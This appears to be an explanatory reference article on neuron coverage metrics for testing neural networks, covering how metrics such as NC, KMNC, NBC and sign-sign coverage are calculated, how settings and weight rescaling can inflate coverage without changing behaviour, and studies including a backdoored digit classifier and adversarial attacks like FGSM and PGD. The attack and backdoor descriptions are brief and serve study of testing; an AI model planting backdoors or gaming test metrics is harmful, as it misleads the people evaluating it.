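# Do coverage metrics for neural networks measure robustness, and how can they be gamed?

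## What is neuron coverage meant to show?

Neuron coverage is the share of a neural network's neurons that at least one input in a set of test inputs has activated. Its users take a higher figure to mean that the tests have exercised more of the network. Four computer scientists at Columbia and Lehigh universities introduced it in 2017, modeling it on code coverage, which programmers have used for decades to find the parts of a program that their tests never run. Other researchers soon proposed variants. These measures are together called coverage metrics, and each turns the activity inside a network into one figure for how much of it the tests exercised.

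### Neurons, activations and attacks

A neural network is a calculation built from small units called neurons, which are arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. Each neuron in a later layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through an activation function. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. A common activation function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. In a classifier, the last layer has one neuron per class, and the class with the largest number is the network's answer. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the answers match the labels on a large collection of examples. People then test the network on a collection of inputs called a test set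 or test suite.

In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) give a toy network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and three neurons without biases, whose weighted sums are 4a + b, −2b and b − a. For a = 0 and b = 1, the sums are 1, −2 and 1, and ReLU turns them into activations of 1, 0 and 1. If any activation above zero counts as coverage, this single input covers two of the three neurons. No test set can cover the second neuron, because −2b is never above zero for any permitted input. Coverage below 100% can therefore mean that the tests missed something, but it can also mean that some neurons cannot be activated.

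Small, deliberate changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make an image classifier misclassify it. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Robustness is how well a network keeps giving correct answers when its inputs are perturbed. Researchers often measure it by the attack success rate, the share of deliberately perturbed inputs that the network gets wrong.

Three methods of making adversarial examples recur in the coverage literature, and all of them use the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would change the network's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every pixel once, by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, whenever the picture ends up more than a fixed distance from the original, moves it back within that distance. The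 Carlini-Wagner attack sets no such limit and instead minimises the sum of the size of the change and a penalty that shrinks as the network's answer moves away from the correct one (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*).

### The analogy with code coverage

Suppose a program calculates the postage for a parcel. Up to 2 kg it charges a flat price, from 2 to 20 kg it charges by the kilo, and above 20 kg it should refuse the parcel. A tester who tries parcels of 1 kg and 5 kg has run two of the three branches, so branch coverage is 67%. If the third branch has a bug and accepts heavy parcels for free, neither test can expose it, because neither runs that branch. A third test with a 25 kg parcel brings coverage to 100% and finds the bug.

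Even full coverage proves little. If the middle branch rounds fractions of a kilo down when it should round them up, the 5 kg parcel runs the faulty line but still gets the right price. A 5.5 kg parcel would have exposed the fault.

How well high coverage indicates effective tests is therefore an empirical question. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied it in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, using five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random test sets from the tests written by the programs' developers, with 1,000 sets at each of several sizes. They then used mutation testing to measure how well each set caught bugs. In mutation testing, a tool makes thousands of copies of a program, each with one small deliberate fault, such as a reversed condition, and a test set's score is the share of faulty copies it detects.

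Across test sets of different sizes, the rank correlation between coverage and the share of faults caught was between 0.79 and 0.95. But a bigger test set both covers more code and catches more faults, and when Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only sets of equal size, the correlation fell for every program. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to essentially zero. For Apache POI, which reads and writes Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size of the set and the kind of coverage. Stricter kinds of coverage were hardly more informative than simple ones. They advised using low coverage as a sign of under-tested code, but not treating high coverage as a sign of good tests. They wrote that setting a fixed coverage level as a target "is unlikely to produce an effective test suite".

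Earlier evidence was more favorable to code coverage. Of the twelve earlier studies that Inozemtseva and Holmes reviewed, eight found some correlation that did not depend on size, and a few found it only at very high coverage, which the random test sets seldom reached. Still, researchers already disagreed about the value of code coverage before anyone applied the idea to neural networks.

### How DeepXplore carried the idea over

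Ordinary code coverage is useless for a neural network, as Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) point out in *DeepXplore*. The program that runs a network executes mostly the same lines for every input, and only the numbers change. When they fed ten randomly chosen inputs to each of 15 networks, the inputs ran 100% of the code every time. A network's behavior depends on its weights, which no programmer wrote, so Pei and colleagues needed to count something other than lines of code.

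DeepXplore measures test coverage by counting the neurons that tests activate. It argues that each neuron tends to pick out its own feature of the input, so it resembles a rule that the network has learned. On this view, a neuron that no test activates resembles a branch of a program that no test runs. The paper illustrates the problem with a toy network that sorts pictures into cars and faces, with one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. Ordinary photographs seldom activate both together, so if the network mistakes a red-nosed clown for a car, ordinary testing will probably miss the error.

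The clown is an odd example because the problem lies in a combination of features, and neuron coverage does not count combinations. A photograph of a pale face and another of a red car would together cover both neurons, giving the same coverage figure as a test with the clown.

The definition itself is short. For a test set T and a threshold t,

NC(T) = (number of neurons whose activation exceeds t for at least one input in T) ÷ (number of neurons in the network).

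The formula printed in the paper has "for all inputs" where the one here has "at least one". The surrounding text makes clear that "at least one" is meant, and under the printed version, adding tests could lower coverage but never raise it.

DeepXplore is also a tool for generating test inputs, and a clever one, because it works without labels. It takes several networks trained for the same job and looks for inputs on which their answers differ. If two networks classify a picture as a face and a third as a car, at least one of them is wrong. The search starts from a seed picture that all the networks put in the same class, c. The tool picks one network at random, and one silent neuron, meaning a neuron that no input so far has pushed above the threshold. Then it alters the picture step by step, following the gradient, so as to increase

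(the other networks' confidence in c) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's confidence in c) + λ₂ × (the silent neuron's activation).

The first two terms push the chosen network's answer away from the others', and the last one raises the silent neuron's output towards the threshold. The user weights these parts with λ₁ and λ₂. Further rules keep the pictures plausible. In most of the image experiments, for example, the tool could only lighten or darken the whole picture. Once the answers differ, the tool saves the picture, updates its record of which neurons have been active, and moves on to the next seed. If every network makes the same mistake, the tool finds nothing, as Pei and colleagues acknowledged.

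The objective includes both disagreements and coverage because a search for disagreements alone might keep finding the same underlying fault, while a search for coverage alone might find few faults.

The tool succeeded at finding errors. From 2,000 seed inputs per network, it found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each network, across handwritten digits, photographs, driving scenes and two kinds of malware. One driving network correctly steered left for a picture of a road, but steered right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker copy.

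There is less evidence for neuron coverage as a measure. Pei and colleagues began by showing that coverage does not reach its maximum straight away. With a threshold of 0.75 (after rescaling activations to run from 0 to 1), the ten random inputs that had run all of the code never covered more than 34% of the neurons. The 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three small classifiers, LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5. The full test set for the PDF malware detectors, however, reached 100%. Neuron coverage therefore has room to vary, as a useful metric must, but these results don't show that it tracks anything a tester cares about.

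A second experiment is more directly relevant to what neuron coverage measures. In LeNet-5, which has 268 neurons, a typical digit activated about 84. Two pictures of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, compared with only 45.9 for two pictures of different digits. A test set with all ten digits should therefore cover more neurons than one containing only eights. This is some evidence that coverage reflects variety, at least when the variety is as coarse as the difference between digits.

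The most telling experiment compared runs without the coverage term (λ₂ = 0) to runs with it (λ₂ = 1) three times, using 2,000 MNIST seeds each time and a threshold of 0.25.

| Run | Neuron coverage, off → on | Disagreements found, off → on | Average pixel distance from the seed, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 | 237.9 → 283.3 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 | 194.6 → 253.2 |
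| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 | 170.8 → 182.7 |

Trying to increase neuron coverage raised it by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements found by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues considered this a gain because, they argued, the remaining disagreements were more diverse and less often repeats of the same fault. That may be true, but nobody counted the underlying faults. They measured diversity by how much the generated pictures differed from their seeds, pixel by pixel, and a picture that differs more doesn't necessarily expose a different fault.

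Pei and colleagues also retrained the three digit classifiers with 100 generated inputs added to the training data, and accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than with the same number of random or adversarial inputs. They did not run this experiment with the coverage term switched off, so we can't tell whether coverage caused the extra improvement.

### Three claims that run together

Neuron coverage has come to serve several purposes, and researchers often switch between them without saying so, so three claims about it need to be considered separately.

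- Claim A: a network with higher coverage is more robust.
- Claim B: a test set with higher coverage is more thorough.
- Claim C: pursuing coverage finds failures, or repairs them.

Claim A compares networks, so a researcher can test it by running one test set through several networks and checking whether those with higher coverage resist attacks better. If the claim is true, the MNIST figures above imply that LeNet-5, at 83.6%, is harder to fool than LeNet-1, at 57.7%. Pei and colleagues did not draw this conclusion from those figures, and the analogy with code doesn't support it, because running more of a program's lines does not make the program more robust.

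Claim B compares test sets on one network, and it is the claim closest to the one programmers make for code coverage. The lesson of Inozemtseva and Holmes applies here too. The test sets must be equal in size, or the effect of size will be attributed to coverage. The claim can be read weakly, to mean that low coverage exposes a gap in the tests, or strongly, to mean that high coverage shows few gaps remain. The strong reading is much harder to establish.

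Claim C concerns what happens when someone tries to raise a coverage metric. Coverage-guided testing does this by keeping inputs that raise the metric, or by steering towards them as DeepXplore does, and some researchers then retrain networks on the results. Claim C could be false even if claim B is true. Coverage might track thoroughness quite well among test sets that people collected for other reasons, but stop tracking it once an optimiser is used to increase coverage, because the optimiser may find inputs that activate neurons and have no other merit.

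These claims are easy to merge. Huang and colleagues, for example, write in their survey that high coverage is a sign that the tests have exercised more of what a network does, so the network is less likely to contain undiscovered bugs. This draws a conclusion about the network from a fact about the tests. The inference may hold if the tests are good and somebody repairs what they find, but the coverage figure guarantees neither condition. Harel-Canada and colleagues noticed a similar gap between claims B and C. Earlier tools used neuron coverage to guide test generation on the "implicit assumption" that raising it makes a test set better.

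### Does anyone require it?

The American standard DO-178B requires a strict form of code coverage, called modified condition/decision coverage, for the most critical aircraft software. Tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Inozemtseva and Holmes doubted that this rule improves quality in proportion to its cost. A similar rule for neural networks would give developers a reason to raise their coverage figure in whatever way was easiest.

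Neuron coverage appears in guidance documents and training courses. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2020) list it with five other coverage measures in TR 29119-11, their guidelines on testing AI-based systems. The document is a technical report, so it imposes no requirements. Johner Institute, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, complained that the report describes each measure in a couple of sentences and does not explain how valid any of them is. It also pointed out that counting a neuron as activated whenever its output exceeds zero does not work for the sigmoid, an older activation function. A sigmoid's output is always positive, so any single test input would cover every such neuron.

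The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which runs a certification scheme for software testers, also teaches neuron coverage. Its *Certified Tester AI Testing (CT-AI) Syllabus* (2021) said that with the threshold at zero, a handful of tests is enough for almost 100% coverage on many networks, so the measure might be most useful as an alarm when a test set fails to reach that level. This is only the weak reading of claim B. The 2021 text also said that there was little objective evidence for any of the proposed measures, and that the same was true of ordinary code coverage after more than 50 years.

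In the new edition of the *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus*, released in April 2026, Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues (2026) describe neuron coverage and two finer-grained metrics as helpful, mainly for revealing parts of a network that the tests have not exercised. They set no target level. They warn that coverage alone does not guarantee that a network will cope with real-world variation, and they tell testers to use adversarial testing as well. Their section on coverage no longer includes the remark about the lack of evidence.

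## How are the main coverage metrics calculated?

Most coverage metrics start from a table of activations, with a row for each neuron and a column for each test input. They differ in the rule that turns this table into a percentage.

The table below describes an invented layer of four ReLU neurons. The second column gives each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data, and the last three columns give its activations for three test inputs.

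| Neuron | Training range | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| B | 0 to 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| C | 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| D | 0 to 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Inputs 1 and 2 stay inside the training ranges. On input 3, B and D exceed their highest training activations, and C falls below its lowest.

### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage (NC) is the percentage of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold t on at least one input, so calculating it requires only the activations and t. With t = 0, every neuron in the example exceeds the threshold, so NC is 100%. With t = 1, NC drops to 75% because D's highest activation is 0.9. With t = 3, only C exceeds the threshold, so NC is 25%.

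Pei and colleagues rescale the activations within each layer before applying the threshold, and Harel-Canada and colleagues do the same. For each input, they subtract the layer's lowest activation from each activation, then divide by the difference between the highest and the lowest. For neurons A to D, input 1 now gives 0.71, 0, 1 and 0.09, input 2 gives 0.41, 0.26, 1 and 0, and input 3 gives 0, 1, 0.23 and 0.35. With t = 0.75, only B and C ever exceed the threshold, so NC is 50%, compared with 100% without rescaling.

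In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) objected to the rescaling because the same rescaled activation means different things for different inputs. For example, neuron D's activation rises from 0.3 on input 1 to 0.5 on input 2, but its rescaled activation falls from 0.09 to 0. They also objected to using one threshold for every neuron, since neurons differ widely in their usual activations. D's activation never went above 0.8 in training, so without rescaling, ordinary inputs will hardly ever cover it at t = 1.

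### Metrics that use the training range

Ma and colleagues instead gave each neuron its own scale, taken from the training data. Their k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) cuts each neuron's training range into k equal sections:

KMNC = (sections that at least one test input reaches) ÷ (k × number of neurons).

With k = 4, A's sections are each 1 wide, and the three inputs reach three of them. The inputs reach two of B's sections, because 2.6 lies outside its range. They reach only one of C's, because 3.5 and 3.2 fall in the same section and 0.6 is outside the range. They reach two of D's. In total, the inputs reach 8 of the 16 sections, or 50%.

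A single input can reach at most one section per neuron, so KMNC for n inputs can't exceed n ÷ k. Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures, through a network called ResNet-50 with k = 10,000. KMNC was 22.8%, out of a possible 50%. *DeepGini* (2019), a paper on ranking test inputs, points out that almost all inputs get the same KMNC when measured individually, for the same reason, so the metric can only compare sets of inputs.

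Two more metrics count activations outside the training range. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) uses both ends of the range, and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) only the upper end:

NBC = (neurons that go above their range + neurons that go below it) ÷ (2 × number of neurons)

SNAC = (neurons that go above their range) ÷ (number of neurons).

In the example, B and D go above their ranges and C goes below its range, so NBC is 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5%, and SNAC is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. No test set could raise NBC above 5 ÷ 8, or 62.5%, because the ranges of A, B and D start at zero and a ReLU neuron can't output less than zero. Ma and colleagues found that SNAC was higher than NBC in most of their measurements on real networks, and suspected that ReLU was the cause.

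### Top-k neuron coverage

Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) needs neither a threshold nor training data, only a ranking of the neurons in each layer. (Its k has nothing to do with the k in KMNC.) In words, the formula that Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) give in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* is

TKNC = (neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test input) ÷ (all neurons).

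With k = 1, the most active neurons for the three inputs are C, C and B, so TKNC is 50%. With k = 2, the top two are C and A for the first two inputs and B and D for the third, so TKNC is 100%.

### Sign-sign coverage

All the metrics so far treat neurons one at a time. To test how the neurons in one layer affect those in the next, *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the criterion for critical aircraft software. In the paper's example, a program's decision depends on whether (a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4. Suppose that b = 1 and c = 5 in two tests, while a is 2 in one and 6 in the other. The decision differs between the tests and only a has changed, so the tests show that the condition a > 3 can change the decision by itself.

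Sign-sign (SS) coverage replaces true and false with on and off. A ReLU neuron is off when its weighted sum is negative and on otherwise. Two test inputs cover a pair of neurons in neighboring layers if the earlier neuron switches between on and off, no other neuron in its layer switches, and the later neuron switches too. Then

SS = (pairs that some two test inputs cover) ÷ (all pairs of neurons in neighboring layers).

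Suppose the example layer feeds a neuron E whose weighted sum is 2B − A. The sum is −2.5 for input 1, 0.8 for input 2 and 5.2 for input 3. Suppose also that each zero in the table comes from a negative sum, so the neuron is off for that input.

- Between inputs 1 and 2, only B switches in the first layer, and E switches too. These inputs cover the pair B–E.
- Between inputs 2 and 3, only A switches, but E stays on, so they cover nothing.
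- Between inputs 1 and 3, E switches, but so do both A and B. Again they cover nothing.

SS coverage is therefore 1 ÷ 4, or 25%.

Sun and colleagues treat a covered pair as evidence that the earlier neuron independently affects the later one. This evidence is weaker than in MC/DC because the other neurons only have to stay on or off, so their activations can still change. For example, the pair B–E counts as covered even though B did not switch E on by itself. A also fell from 2.5 to 1.6 between inputs 1 and 2. If it had stayed at 2.5, E's sum on input 2 would have been −0.1 and E would have stayed off.

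SS coverage is harder to achieve than NC. Sun and colleagues proved that a test set with full SS coverage must turn on every hidden neuron (one between the input and output layers) at least once. They also defined three variants that replace the switch with a large change in value in the earlier neuron (value-sign), the later one (sign-value) or both (value-value). The tester decides what counts as large. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the later neuron's value to double for sign-value coverage and to grow fivefold for value-value coverage, and they described these choices as experimental.

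### Surprise coverage and path coverage

Surprise coverage, as Huang and colleagues describe it, scores each test input by how much its activations in one layer differ from those of the training inputs. It then divides the range from zero to a chosen maximum score into sections and reports the share of sections that contain at least one test input's score.

Path coverage follows chains of neurons through several layers. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, one version measures the share of distinct decision paths that a test set exercises, and another measures how thoroughly the set explores the neurons' outputs along each path.

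### How far the settings move the figure

NC depends heavily on the threshold t. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured NC with rescaling on unaltered images for eight networks, and it averaged 85.6% at t = 0 but 1.2% at t = 0.75. Rescaling helps explain the drop, because if one neuron in a large layer is far more active than the rest, the others all end up close to zero.

The choice of threshold can also change which network scores higher. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports the coverage of standard test sets on five networks, using 14 combinations of metric and setting. The table gives a selection of the results. It includes two of the LeNet digit classifiers, as well as ResNet20, which classifies small colour photographs, and TinyTaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position relative to a runway's centre line.

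| Metric | LeNet-1 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC, t = 0 | 100% | 96% | 100% | 68% |
| NC, t = 0.5 | 31% | 74% | 99% | 62% |
| NC, t = 0.75 | 24% | 67% | 14% | 53% |
| KMNC, k = 10 | 95% | 91% | 99% | 62% |
| KMNC, k = 1,000 | 60% | 59% | 71% | 44% |
| NBC | 0.9% | 0.6% | 6% | 2% |
| Sign-sign | 6% | 11% | 25% | 28% |
| Value-value | 100% | 15% | 100% | 47% |

LeNet-1 has higher coverage than LeNet-5 at t = 0, but at t = 0.75 LeNet-5 has almost three times the coverage of LeNet-1. Usman and colleagues suggest that developers could choose between networks trained for the same task by preferring the one with high coverage on most metrics, but the choice may depend on which metrics and settings they include.

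The important setting for KMNC is k. In the worked example, raising k lowers coverage from 87.5% at k = 2 to 50% at k = 4 and 0.2% at k = 1,000, where the inputs reach 9 of 4,000 sections. Ma and colleagues found the same effect on a real network. The 10,000 MNIST test images gave LeNet-1 a KMNC of 64.5% with k = 1,000 and 37.3% with k = 10,000.

A tester can make NBC and SNAC stricter by requiring activations to pass the training limits by some margin. For LeNet-4, Ma and colleagues measured an NBC of 9.1% with no margin, 0.7% with a margin of half a standard deviation of the neuron's activations, and 0.3% with a full standard deviation.

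Researchers count neurons in different ways. A convolutional layer, the usual kind in image networks, slides a small filter across the picture and produces one output at each position. These outputs form a grid called a feature map. A researcher can count every position as a neuron, or count the whole map as one neuron and, for example, average its outputs. Pei and colleagues list 1,560 neurons for a steering network called DAVE-norminit, while Harel-Canada and colleagues list 82,669 for the same network, most likely because the first team counted maps and the second counted positions.

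Counting each feature map as one neuron, instead of counting each position separately, can raise or lower NC. Suppose A, B, C and D are four positions in one feature map. The map's average activation is 1.58 on input 1, 1.63 on input 2 and 1.03 on input 3. With t = 1 and no rescaling, NC is 75% if we count positions and 100% if we count the map. With t = 2, NC is still 75% if we count positions, but 0% if we count the map.

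Researchers also use the same names for different formulas. Sun and colleagues count a neuron towards KMNC only if the test set reaches all k of its sections, and the survey by Huang and colleagues uses the same definition. With k = 4, this changes the worked example's result from 50% to 0%. Both papers also define NBC using only the upper limit, which makes it identical to SNAC. In the comparison by Usman and colleagues, TKNC for LeNet-1 falls from 88.6% to 1.0% when K goes from 10 to 1,000. Under the formula above, raising K cannot lower TKNC, so their K must mean something else.

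Published figures for the same metric can therefore differ widely. For LeNet-1 and the MNIST test images, Ma and colleagues report an NBC of 43.3%, and Usman and colleagues report 0.87%. Differences in the trained networks or in how neurons were counted could explain the gap. A coverage figure means little without the settings, the counting rule and preferably the code.

### Saturation

A metric is saturated when even a small or poor test set brings it to its maximum. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) used the DeepXplore code to generate tests for LeNet-1 with an activation threshold of t = 0. Two inputs reached 100% neuron coverage (NC), but later inputs exposed many more failures. They attribute the early saturation to most inputs activating every neuron in the network.

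Their other results don't fit this explanation well. Ten random inputs gave an average NC of 30.5% across LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5. If those inputs had covered all of LeNet-1, the average would have been at least 33.3%, even with no coverage of the other two networks. But the tool had found the two inputs that reached 100%, and random inputs may cover less.

Usman and colleagues provide firmer evidence of saturation. In LeNet-5, NC and TKNC reached their maximum with a tenth of the MNIST test set, while KMNC, NBC and SNAC kept rising more gradually as images were added. They also built test sets of 800 images each from one, two, three, five, seven or all ten digits. NC at t = 0 was 100% for every set, so it did not distinguish 800 images of one digit from 800 images of all ten. A saturated NC also can't guide a search, because there are no inactive neurons left to activate.

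Of the 14 combinations of metric and setting, 11 were highest for the set with all ten digits. The other three could not be used to distinguish the sets, because NC at t = 0 stayed at 100% and sign-sign and sign-value coverage both stayed at 0%.

Two further experiments used sets of 1,000 images. In the first, Usman and colleagues replaced up to 10% of the images with adversarial examples made by the fast gradient sign method. Ten of the 14 coverage figures rose. The other four, NC at thresholds of 0, 0.2 and 0.75 and value-value coverage, did not change.

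The other experiment used a network with a backdoor, a hidden fault that an attacker plants through the training data. The attack added a white square to the corner of 600 training images, so that the network learned to classify any image with the square as a "7". When Usman and colleagues added the square to up to 10% of the test images, only five of the 14 figures rose: KMNC with both settings, NBC, SNAC and one version of TKNC. Only these five rose in all three experiments.

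This favors the metrics based on training ranges, but it doesn't show that they respond strongly. Usman and colleagues divided each metric's changes by the difference between its largest and smallest change, so a tiny rise and a large one can look alike in their charts. Accuracy also detected both kinds of bad input, falling from 98.2% to 88.5% in the adversarial experiment and from 98.5% to 89.6% in the backdoor one. It didn't track variety, staying between 95.9% and 97.5% whatever the number of digits. Unlike the coverage metrics, accuracy requires correct labels.

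One way to deal with saturation is to count how often a test set covers each item, as DNNCov, a tool by Usman and colleagues, does. Value-value coverage was 100% both for the clean images and for the set with 10% adversarial examples, but the average number of input pairs covering each pair of neurons rose from about 35,200 to 44,300.

Sekhon and Fleming proposed a finer metric that takes two neurons in a layer and one in the next, and checks which combinations of on and off the tests have produced. With 550 generated inputs, neuron coverage averaged 98.5% over the three LeNets, while their metric averaged only 31%.

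A metric can also be too fine-grained. Ma and colleagues counted distinct top-k neuron patterns, where a pattern combines the k most active neurons from every layer of the network. For the large image classifiers VGG-19 and ResNet-50, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 patterns, whether k was 1, 2 or 3. Almost every photograph had its own pattern, so the metric did little more than count photographs.

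### What each metric costs to compute

NC requires the least computation. It takes one run of the network per test input, one comparison per neuron, and a yes-or-no record for each neuron. TKNC also requires ranking the neurons within each layer.

KMNC, NBC and SNAC first require a run over the training data to find each neuron's range, which takes 60,000 images for MNIST and more than 1.4 million for ImageNet. SNAC then needs one record per neuron, NBC needs two, and KMNC needs k, one for each section of the range. For ResNet-50, with 94,059 neurons and k = 10,000, KMNC has to track about 940 million sections.

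Surprise coverage, as Huang and colleagues describe it, compares every test input with every training input. For MNIST's 10,000 test images, this requires 600 million comparisons per layer.

The number of combinations to check grows fastest for sign-sign coverage and its variants, because they work on pairs of inputs and pairs of neurons. Ten thousand test images make almost 50 million pairs. One of the small networks that Sun and colleagues tested had only 182 hidden neurons, in layers of 87, 33 and 62, but 4,917 pairs between neighboring hidden layers. To reduce the number of pairs, they tried keeping only the ten earlier neurons with the largest weights for each later neuron. Coverage and the share of adversarial examples among the generated tests stayed about the same.

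There are few measurements of how long these metrics take to calculate. Sekhon and Fleming's metric, which uses groups of three neurons, took 2.08 seconds on average to update for LeNet-5, which has 651,720 such groups. Usman and colleagues report only that calculating several metrics together was 2.5 times faster than calculating them one after another.

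## Are networks with higher coverage more robust?

Claim A is that a network with higher coverage is more robust. We can argue against this for neuron coverage (NC) without an experiment, because anyone who can edit the weights of a ReLU network can change its coverage without changing any of its answers. Two networks can therefore have different coverage and exactly the same robustness. Coverage and robustness might still be correlated in networks that nobody has edited this way, and several teams have looked for such a correlation.

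### Same answers, different coverage

Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias doubles the weighted sum going into it, so its activation also doubles (or stays at zero). Halving its outgoing weights cancels this change, so every neuron in the next layer receives the same total as before. This works with any positive number c in place of 2.

*Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) illustrates how rescaling weights can change a neuron's activation without changing the network's output. Its example is a network with one hidden neuron that computes u × ReLU(vx + w). With v = 3, w = 1 and u = 2, an input of x = 1 gives an activation of 4 and an output of 8. If we multiply v and w by 10 and divide u by 10, the activation is 40 and the output is still 8. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that this kind of rescaling preserves the output for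 any neuron in a fully connected ReLU network.

The following application to neuron coverage is this reference's own calculation. It uses a layer of three ReLU neurons with activations of (10, 1, 0) on one input and (8, 0, 1) on another. The calculation rescales each input's activations within the layer to run from 0 to 1, as Pei and colleagues do, and sets the threshold at t = 0.25. It then divides the first neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10, multiplies its outgoing weights by 10, and measures coverage again.

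| | Input 1 | Input 2 | NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 10, 1, 0 | 8, 0, 1 | |
| After layer rescaling | 1, 0.1, 0 | 1, 0, 0.125 | 1/3 |
| Activations with the first neuron scaled by 1/10 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.8, 0, 1 | |
| After layer rescaling | 1, 1, 0 | 0.8, 0, 1 | 3/3 |

Coverage rises from 33% to 100%. To check that the next layer is unaffected, suppose one of its neurons gives these three activations weights of 0.3, 2 and −1. Its sum is 5 on the first input and 1.4 on the second. After the change, the first weight becomes 3, and the sums are still 5 and 1.4.

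A general way to raise coverage without changing the network's outputs is to divide each neuron's activations by the highest one it reaches on the test set and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number. Every active neuron then peaks at 1. On the input where a neuron peaks, no other neuron in its layer is higher, so layer rescaling gives it a 1, unless all neurons in the layer have the same activation. With that exception, every neuron that is active at all on the test set counts as covered at any threshold below 1.

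Scaling can also lower coverage. With t = 0.05, all three original neurons are covered. Multiplying the first neuron's activations by 10 lowers the other two neurons' activations to about 0.01 after layer rescaling, so NC falls to 1/3.

Robustness stays the same because the two versions give the same output for every input, so any adversarial example for one also works on the other. Their outputs will differ only if somebody trains them further, and Lebeurrier and colleagues point out that the versions can then develop very differently.

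Engineers already scale neurons for reasons unrelated to coverage. *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks* (Stock, Graham and colleagues, 2019) scales them after every training step to keep the weights small, which improved accuracy. *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (2019) scales them to prepare networks for low-precision arithmetic. Routine engineering could therefore change a network's neuron coverage as a side effect.

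The same objection has undermined other measures. Some researchers had hoped to judge networks by how far the weights can move from their trained values before the error rises much, but scaling neurons changes some of these measures too, as *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) notes.

### Which metrics and networks the argument affects

Scaling doesn't change KMNC, NBC or SNAC as Ma and colleagues defined them, because they compare each neuron's activation with its own training range, which scales by the same factor. If the first neuron's training range was 0 to 12, an activation of 10 was 83% of the way up. After division by 10, the range is 0 to 1.2 and the activation is 1, which is still 83% of the way up. This holds only if the tester measures the ranges again after scaling.

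Sign-sign coverage is also immune, as is NC with t = 0 and no layer rescaling, because multiplying by a positive number can't switch a neuron on or off.

Rescaling neurons can change top-k neuron coverage (TKNC), because it ranks neurons against each other. With k = 1, the first neuron in the example is the most active on both inputs, so TKNC is 1/3. If we divide its activations by 20, the second neuron is the most active on one input and the third on the other, so TKNC rises to 2/3. Rescaling also changes surprise coverage when that metric uses the Euclidean distance between sets of activations, because neurons with large activations dominate that distance.

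Variances can also be manipulated. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on simplifying networks, notes that multiplying a neuron's activations by s multiplies their variance by s², so scaling can rank neurons with nonzero variance by variance in any order. This matters for neural coverage (NLC), a 2023 metric that adds up the variances and covariances in each layer.

The structure of a network limits how freely anyone can scale it. In a convolutional layer, all positions in a feature map share the same weights and so must share one factor. Residual networks are more constrained because their shortcuts add a layer's input to the output of a later layer, and the sum is correct only if both are on the same scale. Stock and colleagues could handle only shortcuts with their own learned weights, which can absorb the factor, so they left out ResNet-50. Even in a network like ResNet-50, neurons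 that feed only the next layer of the same block can have their own factors.

*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) states that exact scaling is possible if each connection has its own weight and the network has no normalization layers, which bring activations to a standard size. The second condition is stricter than necessary after training, because the common batch-normalization layer then only multiplies and shifts each feature map by fixed numbers, which can be adjusted to include the scaling factor. Exact scaling is still impossible for neurons in the last layer, which have no outgoing weights to compensate, and for activation functions such as the sigmoid, whose output doesn't double when the input doubles.

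Deleting neurons can also raise coverage. The toy network near the start had a neuron with the sum −2b, which no permitted input could activate. Removing it leaves the network's answers unchanged but raises the highest coverage any test set can reach from 2/3 to 2/2. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) describes two other kinds of neuron whose removal doesn't change the network's answers: those whose incoming weights and bias are all zero, and those whose outgoing weights are all zero. But a neuron that is inactive on the test set may still matter for other inputs, so deleting it could change the network's robustness.

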